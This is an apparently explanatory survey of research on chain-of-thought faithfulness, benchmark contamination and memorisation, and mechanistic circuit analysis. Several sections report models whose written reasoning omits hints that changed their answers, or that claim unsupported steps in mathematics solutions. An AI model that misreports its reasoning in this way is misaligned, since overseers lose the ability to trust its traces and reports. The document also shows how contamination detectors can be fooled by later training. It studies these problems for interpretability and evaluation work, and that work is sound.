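The question pairs show that the wording influenced the answers and that the traces didn't include this influence. Whether the model used its traces depends on the kind of contradiction. Some models gave a film one release date for the first question and another for the second. Each answer followed from its own trace, so the bias may have affected the answers through the traces. In rarer cases, the trace was the same for both questions but the model failed to reverse its answer, so at least one answer didn't follow from the trace.

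The same study found that some solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition, reached correct answers without adequate support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a clearly illogical shortcut in 13 of its 69 correct solutions without extended reasoning, and in 5 of 114 with it. In one solution, the model tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The written argument doesn't establish the answer, so the model must have guessed it or had another basis for it. Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because similar shortcuts appeared on problems from an exam held after the model's training data ended.

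### The argument that a trace is not an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues use results like these to argue that the written reasoning alone isn't enough to explain an answer. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

Under one definition, a reasoning trace is faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer causally depends on them, and the trace discloses all the relevant causes. A trace that omits an influential hint is therefore unfaithful, even if the model used every word of the trace.

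Barez and colleagues expect written reasoning to commonly omit parts of how a model reached its answer, because a transformer can follow several routes to an answer at once, while the written reasoning is sequential and describes at most one of them. They note that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models, such as Llama-2 7B, and may not fully carry over to larger ones.

Some of their other evidence has weakened. They treat silent corrections, such as the triangle whose hypotenuse changes from 16 to 13 without comment, as signs of computation outside the trace, citing an earlier version of a study by Arcuschin and colleagues. In the later version, Arcuschin and colleagues found such corrections only where the test questions had probably been in the training data, so recall might explain them.

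A more general objection is that no short explanation lists every cause. As nostalgebraist points out, people leave out many factors when they explain their decisions, and other methods for interpreting networks have similar gaps. METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, likewise treats the written reasoning as a scratchpad that can be informative even when it is incomplete. Barez and colleagues partly agree, since they don't require the written reasoning to match the internal computation step for step.

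The disagreement is therefore largely about which omissions matter. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can usefully check the textbook reasoning, but wouldn't learn from it that the model might fail on a patient who resembles those cases only superficially.

### Leaving out a cause and not using the trace

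Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply most directly to the hint tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that a trace can omit a hint and still carry its influence to the answer. They repeated the hint test on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, and found that the traces for at least 80% of the switched answers didn't acknowledge the hint. They then examined those traces in other ways.

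Replacing the whole reasoning trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model and hint. Those answers depended on the trace. But in most settings the majority of answers stayed the same, which fits the view that models often reach the answer without the written reasoning.

They also adjusted the models' weights to make them forget individual reasoning steps, then asked for an answer without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. The method applies only when a model gives the same answer with and without its trace. A changed answer therefore suggests that the trace describes knowledge the model relies on, but not that the model got its answer from the written text.

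Their most relevant experiment separates the routes by which a hint can act. Let x be the question and c the trace the model writes for it, and let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the trace written for that. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the old trace. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint but supplying the trace that the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% at first, 30% with the hint and the old trace, and 50% with the new trace and no hint. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect 40. The two needn't add up to the total effect, because the hint and the trace can reinforce each other.

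When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for every small model and dataset, even though the traces didn't mention the hint, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger when metadata stated the answer outright, while the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the correct options in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question. With metadata hints, the traces of Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, made the hinted answer less likely, so reasoning training may alter the pattern.

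This is good evidence that a model can use its written reasoning even when that reasoning doesn't mention the hint. But it doesn't rule out post-hoc reasoning, because traces often state their conclusion. If a model settles on B because of a hint and then writes an argument ending in "so the answer is B", that trace will push the model towards B even after the hint is removed. The experiment would then show a large indirect effect, even though the hint had fixed the answer before the model wrote the argument.

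Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions reflect incomplete reporting, because a model that leaves out a hint in one trace may mention it in another. With the professor's opinion as the hint, one of the small models mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts on almost 90% of questions. But the chance of at least one mention grows with the number of attempts, so even a hint mentioned at random in 5% of traces would appear at least once in 16 attempts 56% of the time. The results for the metadata and black-square hints are more informative. Extra attempts barely helped the small models with these hints, which suggests that some influences rarely appear in the text however many traces are sampled.

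## The view that the answer is recalled from training data

A model that doesn't use its written reasoning may have remembered the answer instead of calculating it internally. Many popular test sets have been online for years, often with full solutions, and developers train models on much of the web. Memory may therefore account for much of a good score.

Researchers have strong evidence that some models have memorised test questions. Showing that memory produced a given answer is much harder, because a model that has memorised an answer may also be able to work it out.

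### Three kinds of memorisation

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Jack has a stack of books 12 inches thick, 80 pages make an inch, and there are 6 books. How many pages does each book have on average? The answer is 12 × 80 ÷ 6 = 160.

Verbatim storage means the model saw this exact text in training and can reproduce it. Exposure to near copies means it saw the same problem in other words, such as a version about Maria's pile of tomes with the same numbers, and learned to connect the situation with the answer 160. Practice on a type of problem means it saw many similar exercises with other numbers. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen 3 questions in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still need several steps of reasoning to answer its next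 question, while the second may need only a familiar pattern.

If a model has memorised the problem word for word, or a near copy of it, it can go straight from the question to 160 without using the trace. But if the training data included a worked solution, the model may recite it and then take the answer from the text it has just written. The answer then depends on the trace, even though the model isn't solving the problem afresh.

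A model that has practised such problems still has to combine 12, 80 and 6, either in its written reasoning or in its layers, because practice doesn't give it the answer to recall. Practice can make the written reasoning unnecessary, but only by making the internal calculation easier.

These differences lead to different predictions:

| Test | Verbatim storage | Near copies | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
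| Show the opening words and ask for the rest | The original wording | Usually other wording | Other wording |
| Reword the question and demand an immediate answer | 160, unless the new wording prevents recall | 160 | 160, if the model can calculate it internally |
| Change the numbers and demand an immediate answer | Perhaps still 160 | Perhaps still 160 | The new answer, if the model can calculate it internally |

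### Completing a question from its opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether Qwen2.5, a family of open models with unusually good results in mathematics, had memorised problems word for word. They gave the models the first part of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and let them continue. A model is unlikely to guess the exact wording of a question it has never seen, so an exact continuation would suggest memorisation.

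Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, did so in 3.8%. Neither model reproduced any endings word for word on LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than Qwen2.5. The new problems are a useful comparison because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of each new problem, each model completed 5% of them exactly.

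Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it did in 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, but in only 2% of the new ones. They take this as evidence of contamination, and for the questions themselves it is hard to see another explanation.

It is less clear whether the model also recalls the answers. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly completed the question, with the condition that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then wrote out some reasoning and gave the answer, 7. The model must have stored the question. But once the full question was in the text, it could have found the answer by counting the divisors of 24 other than 1, so the test doesn't show that it had stored the answer or ignored its reasoning.

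The continuations also contained coherent solutions and Python code that was never run. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data included problems with detailed solutions. If so, some of these continuations may be recited from memory.

Reinforcement learning experiments provided further evidence of recall. Earlier studies had found that training Qwen2.5 with random rewards still improved its scores on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, then repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic expressions of five or ten steps, which the model could not have seen. On these expressions, only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

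They attribute this to clipping, a rule that limits how far one training update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so that limit never applies, and random rewards tend to make the token more likely. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the effect largely disappears. Random rewards could therefore bring out answers to which the model already gives a high probability, including remembered ones. However, a model can also give a high probability to an answer it has calculated, and long decimal arithmetic differs from competition problems in more ways than being new to the model.

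### Changing the question

A second group of tests changes the question and checks whether the model's answer changes with it. One early version, GSM1k, introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), used new questions similar to those in GSM8K. Leading models did only slightly worse on it. According to Lan and colleagues, its creators took this as a sign that the models had learned to solve such problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) replaced the fixed questions with many controlled variants, so that remembering one answer was no longer enough.

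A large drop in score on new questions suggests that memory inflated the old score. A small drop shows that the model can solve such problems, but it may still have remembered the answers to the old ones.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, examined the questions where recall and internal computation are easiest to confuse. They gave three reasoning models 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages and kept those that a model answered correctly in at least one of ten attempts without a reasoning trace. Then they changed one number in each problem so that the original answer would be wrong.

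In English, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still gave the old answer to 32% of the edited questions when it wrote no trace, and to 20% with a new trace. In Swahili, the smallest model's rate fell from 52% to 19%. These figures overstate recall because around 10% of the edits had accidentally left the answer unchanged. With ten attempts per question, a model might also give the old answer by chance.

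Liu and colleagues conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly recompute them. The models repeated the old answer at low rates, which is evidence against widespread recall. But a model that doesn't repeat the old answer may be guessing rather than calculating the new one.

Liu and colleagues also reworded the questions without changing the numbers. The largest model then answered 81% of the English questions correctly without a reasoning trace and 99% with one. The rewording may not explain all of the missing 19%, because the researchers had selected questions that the model got right at least once in ten attempts, and it might have missed some of them in another ten even with the original wording. In a small test by Reddy and Karmakar (*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, 2026), GPT-4o did better on reworded questions than on the originals.

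Liu and colleagues see the models' success on reworded questions as a sign of genuine reasoning. Their success suggests that the models don't depend on exact wording, but a model that had learned from near copies of the questions would also succeed. Changing a number in the question is more informative, because neither the original question nor a near copy gives the new answer.

### When ordinary arithmetic looks like memory

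Changing the meaning of the arithmetic signs while keeping the numbers the same can also make a remembered answer wrong. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) did this to GSM8K in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* and called the result GSM8K+. In one problem, a + b might mean a + b − 2. The prompt stated the new definitions.

They trained small models to write each solution as a list of steps that a program could run, and then to state an answer. Because the program applied the new definitions, the model only had to choose the right steps. For Qwen3-4B, 44.29% of the lists produced the correct result. The model's own answers were correct only 0.20% of the time, but 42.0% matched the answers to the original GSM8K questions.

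Senatorov and colleagues say the model was giving memorised answers. They had already found signs that GSM8K was in its training data. They compared how well a model predicts a question on its own with how well it predicts the same question after seeing another from the same set. An extra example usually helps, so if it makes the prediction worse, the model may have memorised the text. The prediction got worse for 28.2% of GSM8K questions with Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.3% for an older model whose training data predated GSM8K.

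But ordinary arithmetic would give the same answers. If the model ignored the new definitions and calculated 12 × 80 ÷ 6 in the usual way, it would get 160 even if it had never seen the original problem about Jack's books. The numbers fit this explanation well, since a model that chose the right steps in 44% of cases and then applied ordinary arithmetic would match the original answers about as often.

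The researchers also edited the steps and checked whether the stated answer changed to match. On GSM8K+, the models they had trained never gave the matching answer both before and after the edit. The models may have ignored the steps, but the program again used the new definitions, so a model that followed the edited steps with ordinary arithmetic would also have failed. Changing the numbers as well as the signs would distinguish these explanations, because a model relying on memory would tend to give the old answer, while a model using ordinary arithmetic would give a new but wrong one.

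### Removing the trace

If a model can answer a hard question without writing out any reasoning, it may have remembered the answer. Lan and colleagues' Zero-CoT Probe tests for this by removing the whole reasoning trace. For open models, they began the reply with "The final answer is" and an opening bracket, so that the model had to fill in the answer at once. With commercial models, they could only give an instruction to answer directly, which GPT-4o followed on 94.2% of the original MATH-500 questions.

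A right answer under these conditions could also come from internal computation. Lan and colleagues therefore created a matching question for each original, with a different story and different numbers but the same steps. In the new version of Jack's problem, Emily has a stack of 5 notebooks 15 inches high, and 90 pages make an inch, so the answer is 270 pages per notebook. Human raters checked 100 of the new questions from each of two test sets. They found 99 correct in each set, and judged 93 in one set and 94 in the other to be as difficult as the originals.

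The researchers first tried the probe on questions that the developers' reports listed as the models' training data. For comparison, they used GSM1k, which came out after the models' training data ended. The table gives the percentage of questions that the models answered correctly without a trace.

| Model and test set | Original | Reworded | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
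| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1k | 23.3 | not reported | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1k | 16.0 | not reported | 18.3 |

The models did better on questions they had seen, even after rewording, but showed no clear advantage on the originals in GSM1k. Lan and colleagues also shortened the traces gradually. There was no gap between contaminated and clean questions with a full trace, but one appeared and widened as they cut more, and it was largest with no trace. Qwen2.5-Math answered 95.8% of the GSM8K questions correctly in their original form and 96.2% with new numbers.

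### How much of the score is recall?

A simple calculation shows why the matching questions are essential. Let c be the proportion of questions that the model can answer without a trace by calculating (or guessing), and r the proportion whose answers it remembers. If remembering an answer is unrelated to being able to calculate it, then

accuracy on the originals = c + r(1 − c)

accuracy with new numbers = c

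gap = r(1 − c)

For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH, c is 0.313 and the gap is 0.18, so r is about 0.26. The model's 49.3% would then consist of about 18 points from memory alone, 23 from calculation alone and 8 from questions where either would have been enough. Without the matching questions, someone might wrongly credit all 49.3 points to recall or to internal computation. The estimate applies only to the whole set, so it can't be used to tell which route the model took on any one question.

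The same formula explains why recall is hard to detect when the model writes a trace. If the model can solve 96% of the questions by writing out its reasoning, memory can help only with the remaining 4%. The gap will also shrink as models get better at calculating without writing. If c rose to 0.9 while r stayed at 0.26, the gap would fall from 18 points to 2.6, although the model would remember just as many answers.

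GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the original MATH-500 questions and 32.9% on the matching ones, and the probe flagged it as contaminated. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, and the probe did not flag it. Since GPT-5.1 still failed most of the questions without written reasoning, better internal calculation probably doesn't explain the smaller gap between its scores. Lan and colleagues say they can't determine the cause and make no claim about what was in GPT-5.1's training data.

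They report their results as a contamination confidence between 0.5 and 1. It starts from p, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no contamination. When p is below about 0.37, they calculate

B = 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p)

confidence = B ÷ (B + 1)

where e is about 2.718. A p of 0.01 gives a B of about 8 and a confidence of 0.89. B is the most that the result could favour contamination, so 0.89 is an upper limit on the probability of contamination for someone who started out thinking it as likely as not.

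Lan and colleagues also use the confidence score to measure how severe the contamination is. This is harder to defend, because the score also rises with the number of questions. In one of their tests, a contaminated model had a gap of 10 points on both 50 and 1,000 questions, but the score rose from 0.578 to 1.000 with the larger sample. The size of the gap is a better guide to how much the model remembers.

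Finally, truncation shows what a model can do without a written trace, which may differ from what it does with one. Qwen2.5-Math solved almost every new GSM8K question when it could write out its reasoning, so it could have solved the old ones the same way, even where it had also memorised the answer.

### Why contamination is hard to rule out

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* why it is risky to conclude that a model reasoned its way to its answers because a test found no contamination. They trained models on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, using solutions written by a stronger model. They then tried ten detection methods and measured how often each gave a higher contamination score to a question the model had seen than to one it hadn't. Random guessing would score 50%.

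The contamination raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score to 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after similar training on clean data. A simple method for detecting contamination, based on how well the model predicts a response, at first scored 75.5%. After a short period of reinforcement learning on other questions, the method scored only 61.3%, but the model kept most of its advantage, with an average score of 45.6%.

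Wang and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that Wu and colleagues also use to explain the effect of random rewards. Clipping made the model's confidence on unseen questions more like its confidence on seen ones, and many detectors rely on the difference between the two. When Wang and colleagues removed clipping, the detector's score dropped by 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

Contamination was even harder to detect when it happened at the end of training. Wang and colleagues trained models that had already learned to reason on benchmark questions with full reasoning traces. One model based on Llama improved from 48.4% to 60.1%, but most detectors did little better than chance. The method that asks a model to complete a question from its opening words scored 50.3% on that model.

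The contaminated models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen. This suggests they had learned something about the type of problem as well as the particular questions, so memorisation and practice may be hard to separate even when researchers control the training data.

The Zero-CoT Probe may be more robust. Lan and colleagues trained two models on reworded benchmark questions and then with reinforcement learning, and the probe still detected the contamination. They also tried to defeat the probe by training a model on versions with changed numbers, but the model still did better on the originals (39.2% to 28.6%). If training on varied examples did remove the gap, they would count the result as real ability, because the model would have learned to solve the problem.

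### Learning a method instead of an answer

The strongest evidence against recall as a general explanation comes from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), a study of two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. They then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the responses, including the written reasoning.

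The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it and train the model again, which would be far too expensive to do for every document. Ruis and colleagues instead estimated the effect of giving document x slightly more weight in training:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is its error on the document, and f measures how well it predicts the response. The gradients, marked ∇, describe how small changes in θ would affect L and f. H is the curvature of the training error, which determines how much emphasising the document in training would change θ. In a separate check, removing the highest-scoring documents from a smaller training set and retraining reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

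The researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Other documents in the sample contained answers to some of the steps, but they had less influence.

A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence others with different numbers. Many of the influential documents explained how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code. For the larger model, such documents were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope problems. This would be expected if the model had learned a method from them, whereas a model that looked up stored answers should depend on different documents for different numbers.

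The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and the rest may have contained highly influential answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant. Their estimates also leave out the attention heads, and the questions were much easier than those in current benchmarks. They don't deny that models can retrieve answers to questions that appeared in their training data.

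These results suggest that the model applies a learned method rather than recalling stored answers, but they don't show that the answer came from the written reasoning. A model can learn from a document how to calculate a slope, then apply the method either in its written reasoning or in hidden computation.

An unsolved problem would provide a cleaner test. If a model proved a conjecture that nobody had proved before, it could not have recalled the finished proof, although it might well have recalled techniques and earlier results that it needed.

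## The view that a behaviour comes from a small circuit

On this view, a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right form of a verb, comes from a small circuit in the network, perhaps a few dozen attention heads or neurons. Researchers can find these parts, switch them off and describe what each one does. Such a description could reveal steps in the computation that the model never wrote down.

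There is good evidence that a few parts of a model can be enough to perform one simple task, but much less evidence that researchers could explain a whole model this way.

### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers start by choosing a task and a score. One popular task is subject-verb agreement, where a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents". The usual score, m, is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A logit is the raw number the network gives a token before converting these numbers into probabilities.

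Next, they rank the network's parts by causal effect. Activation patching measures this directly. For a part n, a prompt x ("The parents") and a contrasting prompt x′ ("The parent"), the effect is

c(n) = average of [m(x, with n set to its value on x′) − m(x)]

over many such pairs. If patching a neuron makes the score drop sharply, that neuron was helping the model to choose "are".

Patching takes a separate run for every part, so researchers often estimate the effect from a gradient, which describes how the score responds to a small change in the part's activity:

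c(n) ≈ average of [(n(x′) − n(x)) × ∂m/∂n]

If a neuron's activity would fall from 2 to 0.5, and the score rises by 0.4 for each unit of activity, the estimated effect on the score is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. One set of gradients gives estimates for every part of the network, but they can be badly wrong because the network isn't linear. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared these estimates with the results of real patching on 100 prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was only 0.006. The paper's own method, which treats the nonlinear steps as constants when it computes the gradient, had a correlation of 0.956.

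Finally, researchers keep the parts with the largest helpful effects and ablate the rest, usually by fixing each one at its average activity.

### Scoring a circuit

Let M be the full model, C the circuit and C̄ its complement, meaning every part outside the circuit. Then m(C) is the average score when only the circuit works normally, and m(∅) is the average score when every part is ablated. The two standard measures, as Arora, Wu and colleagues define them in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), are

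faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated model 0.5. The circuit alone scores 3.65 and its complement alone 0.85. Then

faithfulness = (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9

completeness = (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1

The circuit alone reproduces 90% of the behaviour (a faithfulness of 0.9), and the rest of the network reproduces only 10% (a completeness of 0.1). A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Neither number measures whether the model's written reasoning is faithful.

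Both numbers are necessary. If the complement also scored 3.65, its completeness would be 0.9, and the circuit would be only one of at least two routes to the same behaviour, which is overdetermination inside the network. If both numbers were close to zero, neither the circuit nor the rest of the network could do the task alone.

The results also depend on which parts the researchers consider. If they consider only neurons, ablating "every part" leaves the attention heads running, so a faithfulness of 1 doesn't mean that the chosen neurons could do the task by themselves.

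### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the right name (here, Mary) a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

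The circuit they found works in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads pick up this signal and steer attention away from John.
3. A last group of heads attends to the remaining name, Mary, and copies it to the output.

The circuit has 26 attention heads, including supporting heads and some that work against the right answer. On its own, it came within 0.46 of the full model's score, reaching 87% of that score. But Wang and colleagues left every MLP intact for this test. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

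They had also noticed that backup heads take over when the main name-copying heads stop working, so they used a stricter test of completeness than the formula above. If a circuit matches the model, removing the same heads from both should have the same effect, whichever heads are removed. The circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole groups with the same function. But a search for the worst cases found sets where the circuit's score and the model's score differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's whole score.

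A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer, came within 0.1 of the model's score. It would have been the better explanation if judged only on faithfulness, but the stricter test showed more easily that parts were missing.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits made up of individual MLP neurons in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of agreement task, including sentences with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each task they selected neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

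The connections between neurons were less sparse. Starting with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

They also looked for hidden steps in the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin" at once, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas without writing "Texas". Their method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activity by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

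This is fairly direct evidence that the model takes an intermediate step in its hidden computation. The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because they were easy to interpret, so these neurons aren't the whole mechanism. Finding a circuit also doesn't show whether an answer was recalled or computed. Here the model seems to do some of both, retrieving two stored facts and combining them.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues found an even smaller circuit, for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers (*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, 2026). The circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Given "The key to the cabinet", ten neurons at "key" process whether the subject is singular or plural, the head carries this information to the end of the text, and the other eight neurons influence the choice between "is" and "are" there.

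Yao and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency, which resemble the standard scores but aren't the same. The intact model preferred the correct verb by 3.48 on average, measured as a difference in log probability. With the circuit ablated, this fell to 0.76:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

To measure sufficiency, they copied the circuit's activity from the plural version of a sentence into the singular one, and vice versa. A perfect swap would have turned 3.48 into −3.48, and they got −2.29:

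sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

For comparison, they did the same with the head and all the neurons in the layers and positions they considered, about 6,000 times as many neurons. That raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%.

These 19 parts can largely control the choice of verb, but they might not be able to make it alone, since the rest of the model keeps running during the swap. The circuit carries over to other sentences, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82% on 80 examples from Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues pruned it partly by hand and don't regard it as the complete mechanism, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

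The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training and stayed good at it, but its circuit kept changing. The computation moved from two attention heads to a third, and the circuit came to need fewer neurons. A model's behaviour can therefore stay much the same while the mechanism behind it changes.

### Models built to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a model so that its circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

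The researchers wrote 20 tasks that required the model to choose between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task to a set standard. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. The circuit alone did the task almost perfectly. Across the tasks, removing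 the circuits severely damaged performance.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute this average. The full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and so did dense models of similar ability. They had used the circuit to predict a mistake in the full model, which is more convincing than a high faithfulness score.

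These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. They worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Their findings may also depend on the models' unusual training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many weights in such models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

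Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited a model's activity instead of its weights. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, can use only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer at any position in the text. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with 98% probability. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of that probability, and removing the circuit left 20% of it. Both figures are plain ratios, with no baseline subtracted.

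Eleven neurons is less remarkable in this model than in an ordinary one, because at most 40 can be active at any one position. But Korznikov and colleagues tried 16 prompts and found a circuit that kept at least 95% of the probability for 15 of them, with a median of 12 neurons.

Some of these circuits were faithful but far from complete. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to keep 96% of the probability of "mirror". But removing those three still left about 90% of that probability, so other neurons could produce the same word.

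### A circuit for one question

Most of these circuits cover a whole type of sentence. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look instead for the connections behind a model's answer to a single prompt. They tested this on grammar, arithmetic, science questions and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The model had to give the letter of its answer immediately, so these circuits describe answers given without written reasoning.

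The usual faithfulness score works poorly on single questions. Wu and Barez use the score on an altered prompt as the baseline, and if the model does almost as well on that prompt, the formula divides by a number close to zero. For one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04, the altered prompt −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The usual formula gave the circuit a faithfulness of 2.15, although it didn't match the model at all well. They therefore measure how far the circuit is from the model in either direction:

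1 − min(|m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(altered prompt)|, 1)

For the marketing question, this gives 0.

By this measure, 5,000 of the 386,713 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (1.3%) were enough for an average score of about 0.6 on MMLU questions. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5,000 connections (0.3%) gave a score of about 0.4.

To find such small circuits, Wu and Barez rephrased each question nine times, built a circuit from each of the ten versions, and kept the one that scored highest on the original question. Without this step, they needed about 200,000 connections to reach a score of 0.6. Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same score they report makes the result look better, but it can't fully explain the result, because the best of ten random circuits of this size scored only about 0.2 on astronomy questions.

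The altered prompt limits what the circuits explain. It keeps the four options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The connections outside the circuit carry activity from this prompt, so the circuit covers the effect of the question but not what the model does with the options alone. For instance, if the model tends to choose the first option whatever the question, the circuit may not include the parts responsible.

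### What counts as one part

These circuits range from 11 parts to 5,000, but the numbers don't measure the same thing.

| Circuit | Size | What counts as one part | What was still active outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 | An attention head | All the MLPs |
| Arora and colleagues | About 200 | A neuron | The attention heads |
| Yao and colleagues | 19 | A neuron or an attention head | In the swap test, the whole network |
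| Gao and colleagues, quotation marks | 12 | A neuron or a single channel | Only fixed average values |
| Korznikov and colleagues, "eat" | 11 | A neuron | The attention heads |
| Wu and Barez | 5,000 | A connection between whole heads or MLPs | The other connections, with activity from the altered prompt |

The indirect-object circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues put it at 1.1% of the model because they count each head separately at every position in the sentence, and the circuit uses each head at only a few positions.

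The size of a circuit depends on the units chosen to describe it, even within one MLP. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLP's outputs, each of which mixes many neurons. They suggest that the MLP's nonlinear function makes neurons more likely to take on distinct roles because it acts on each neuron separately.

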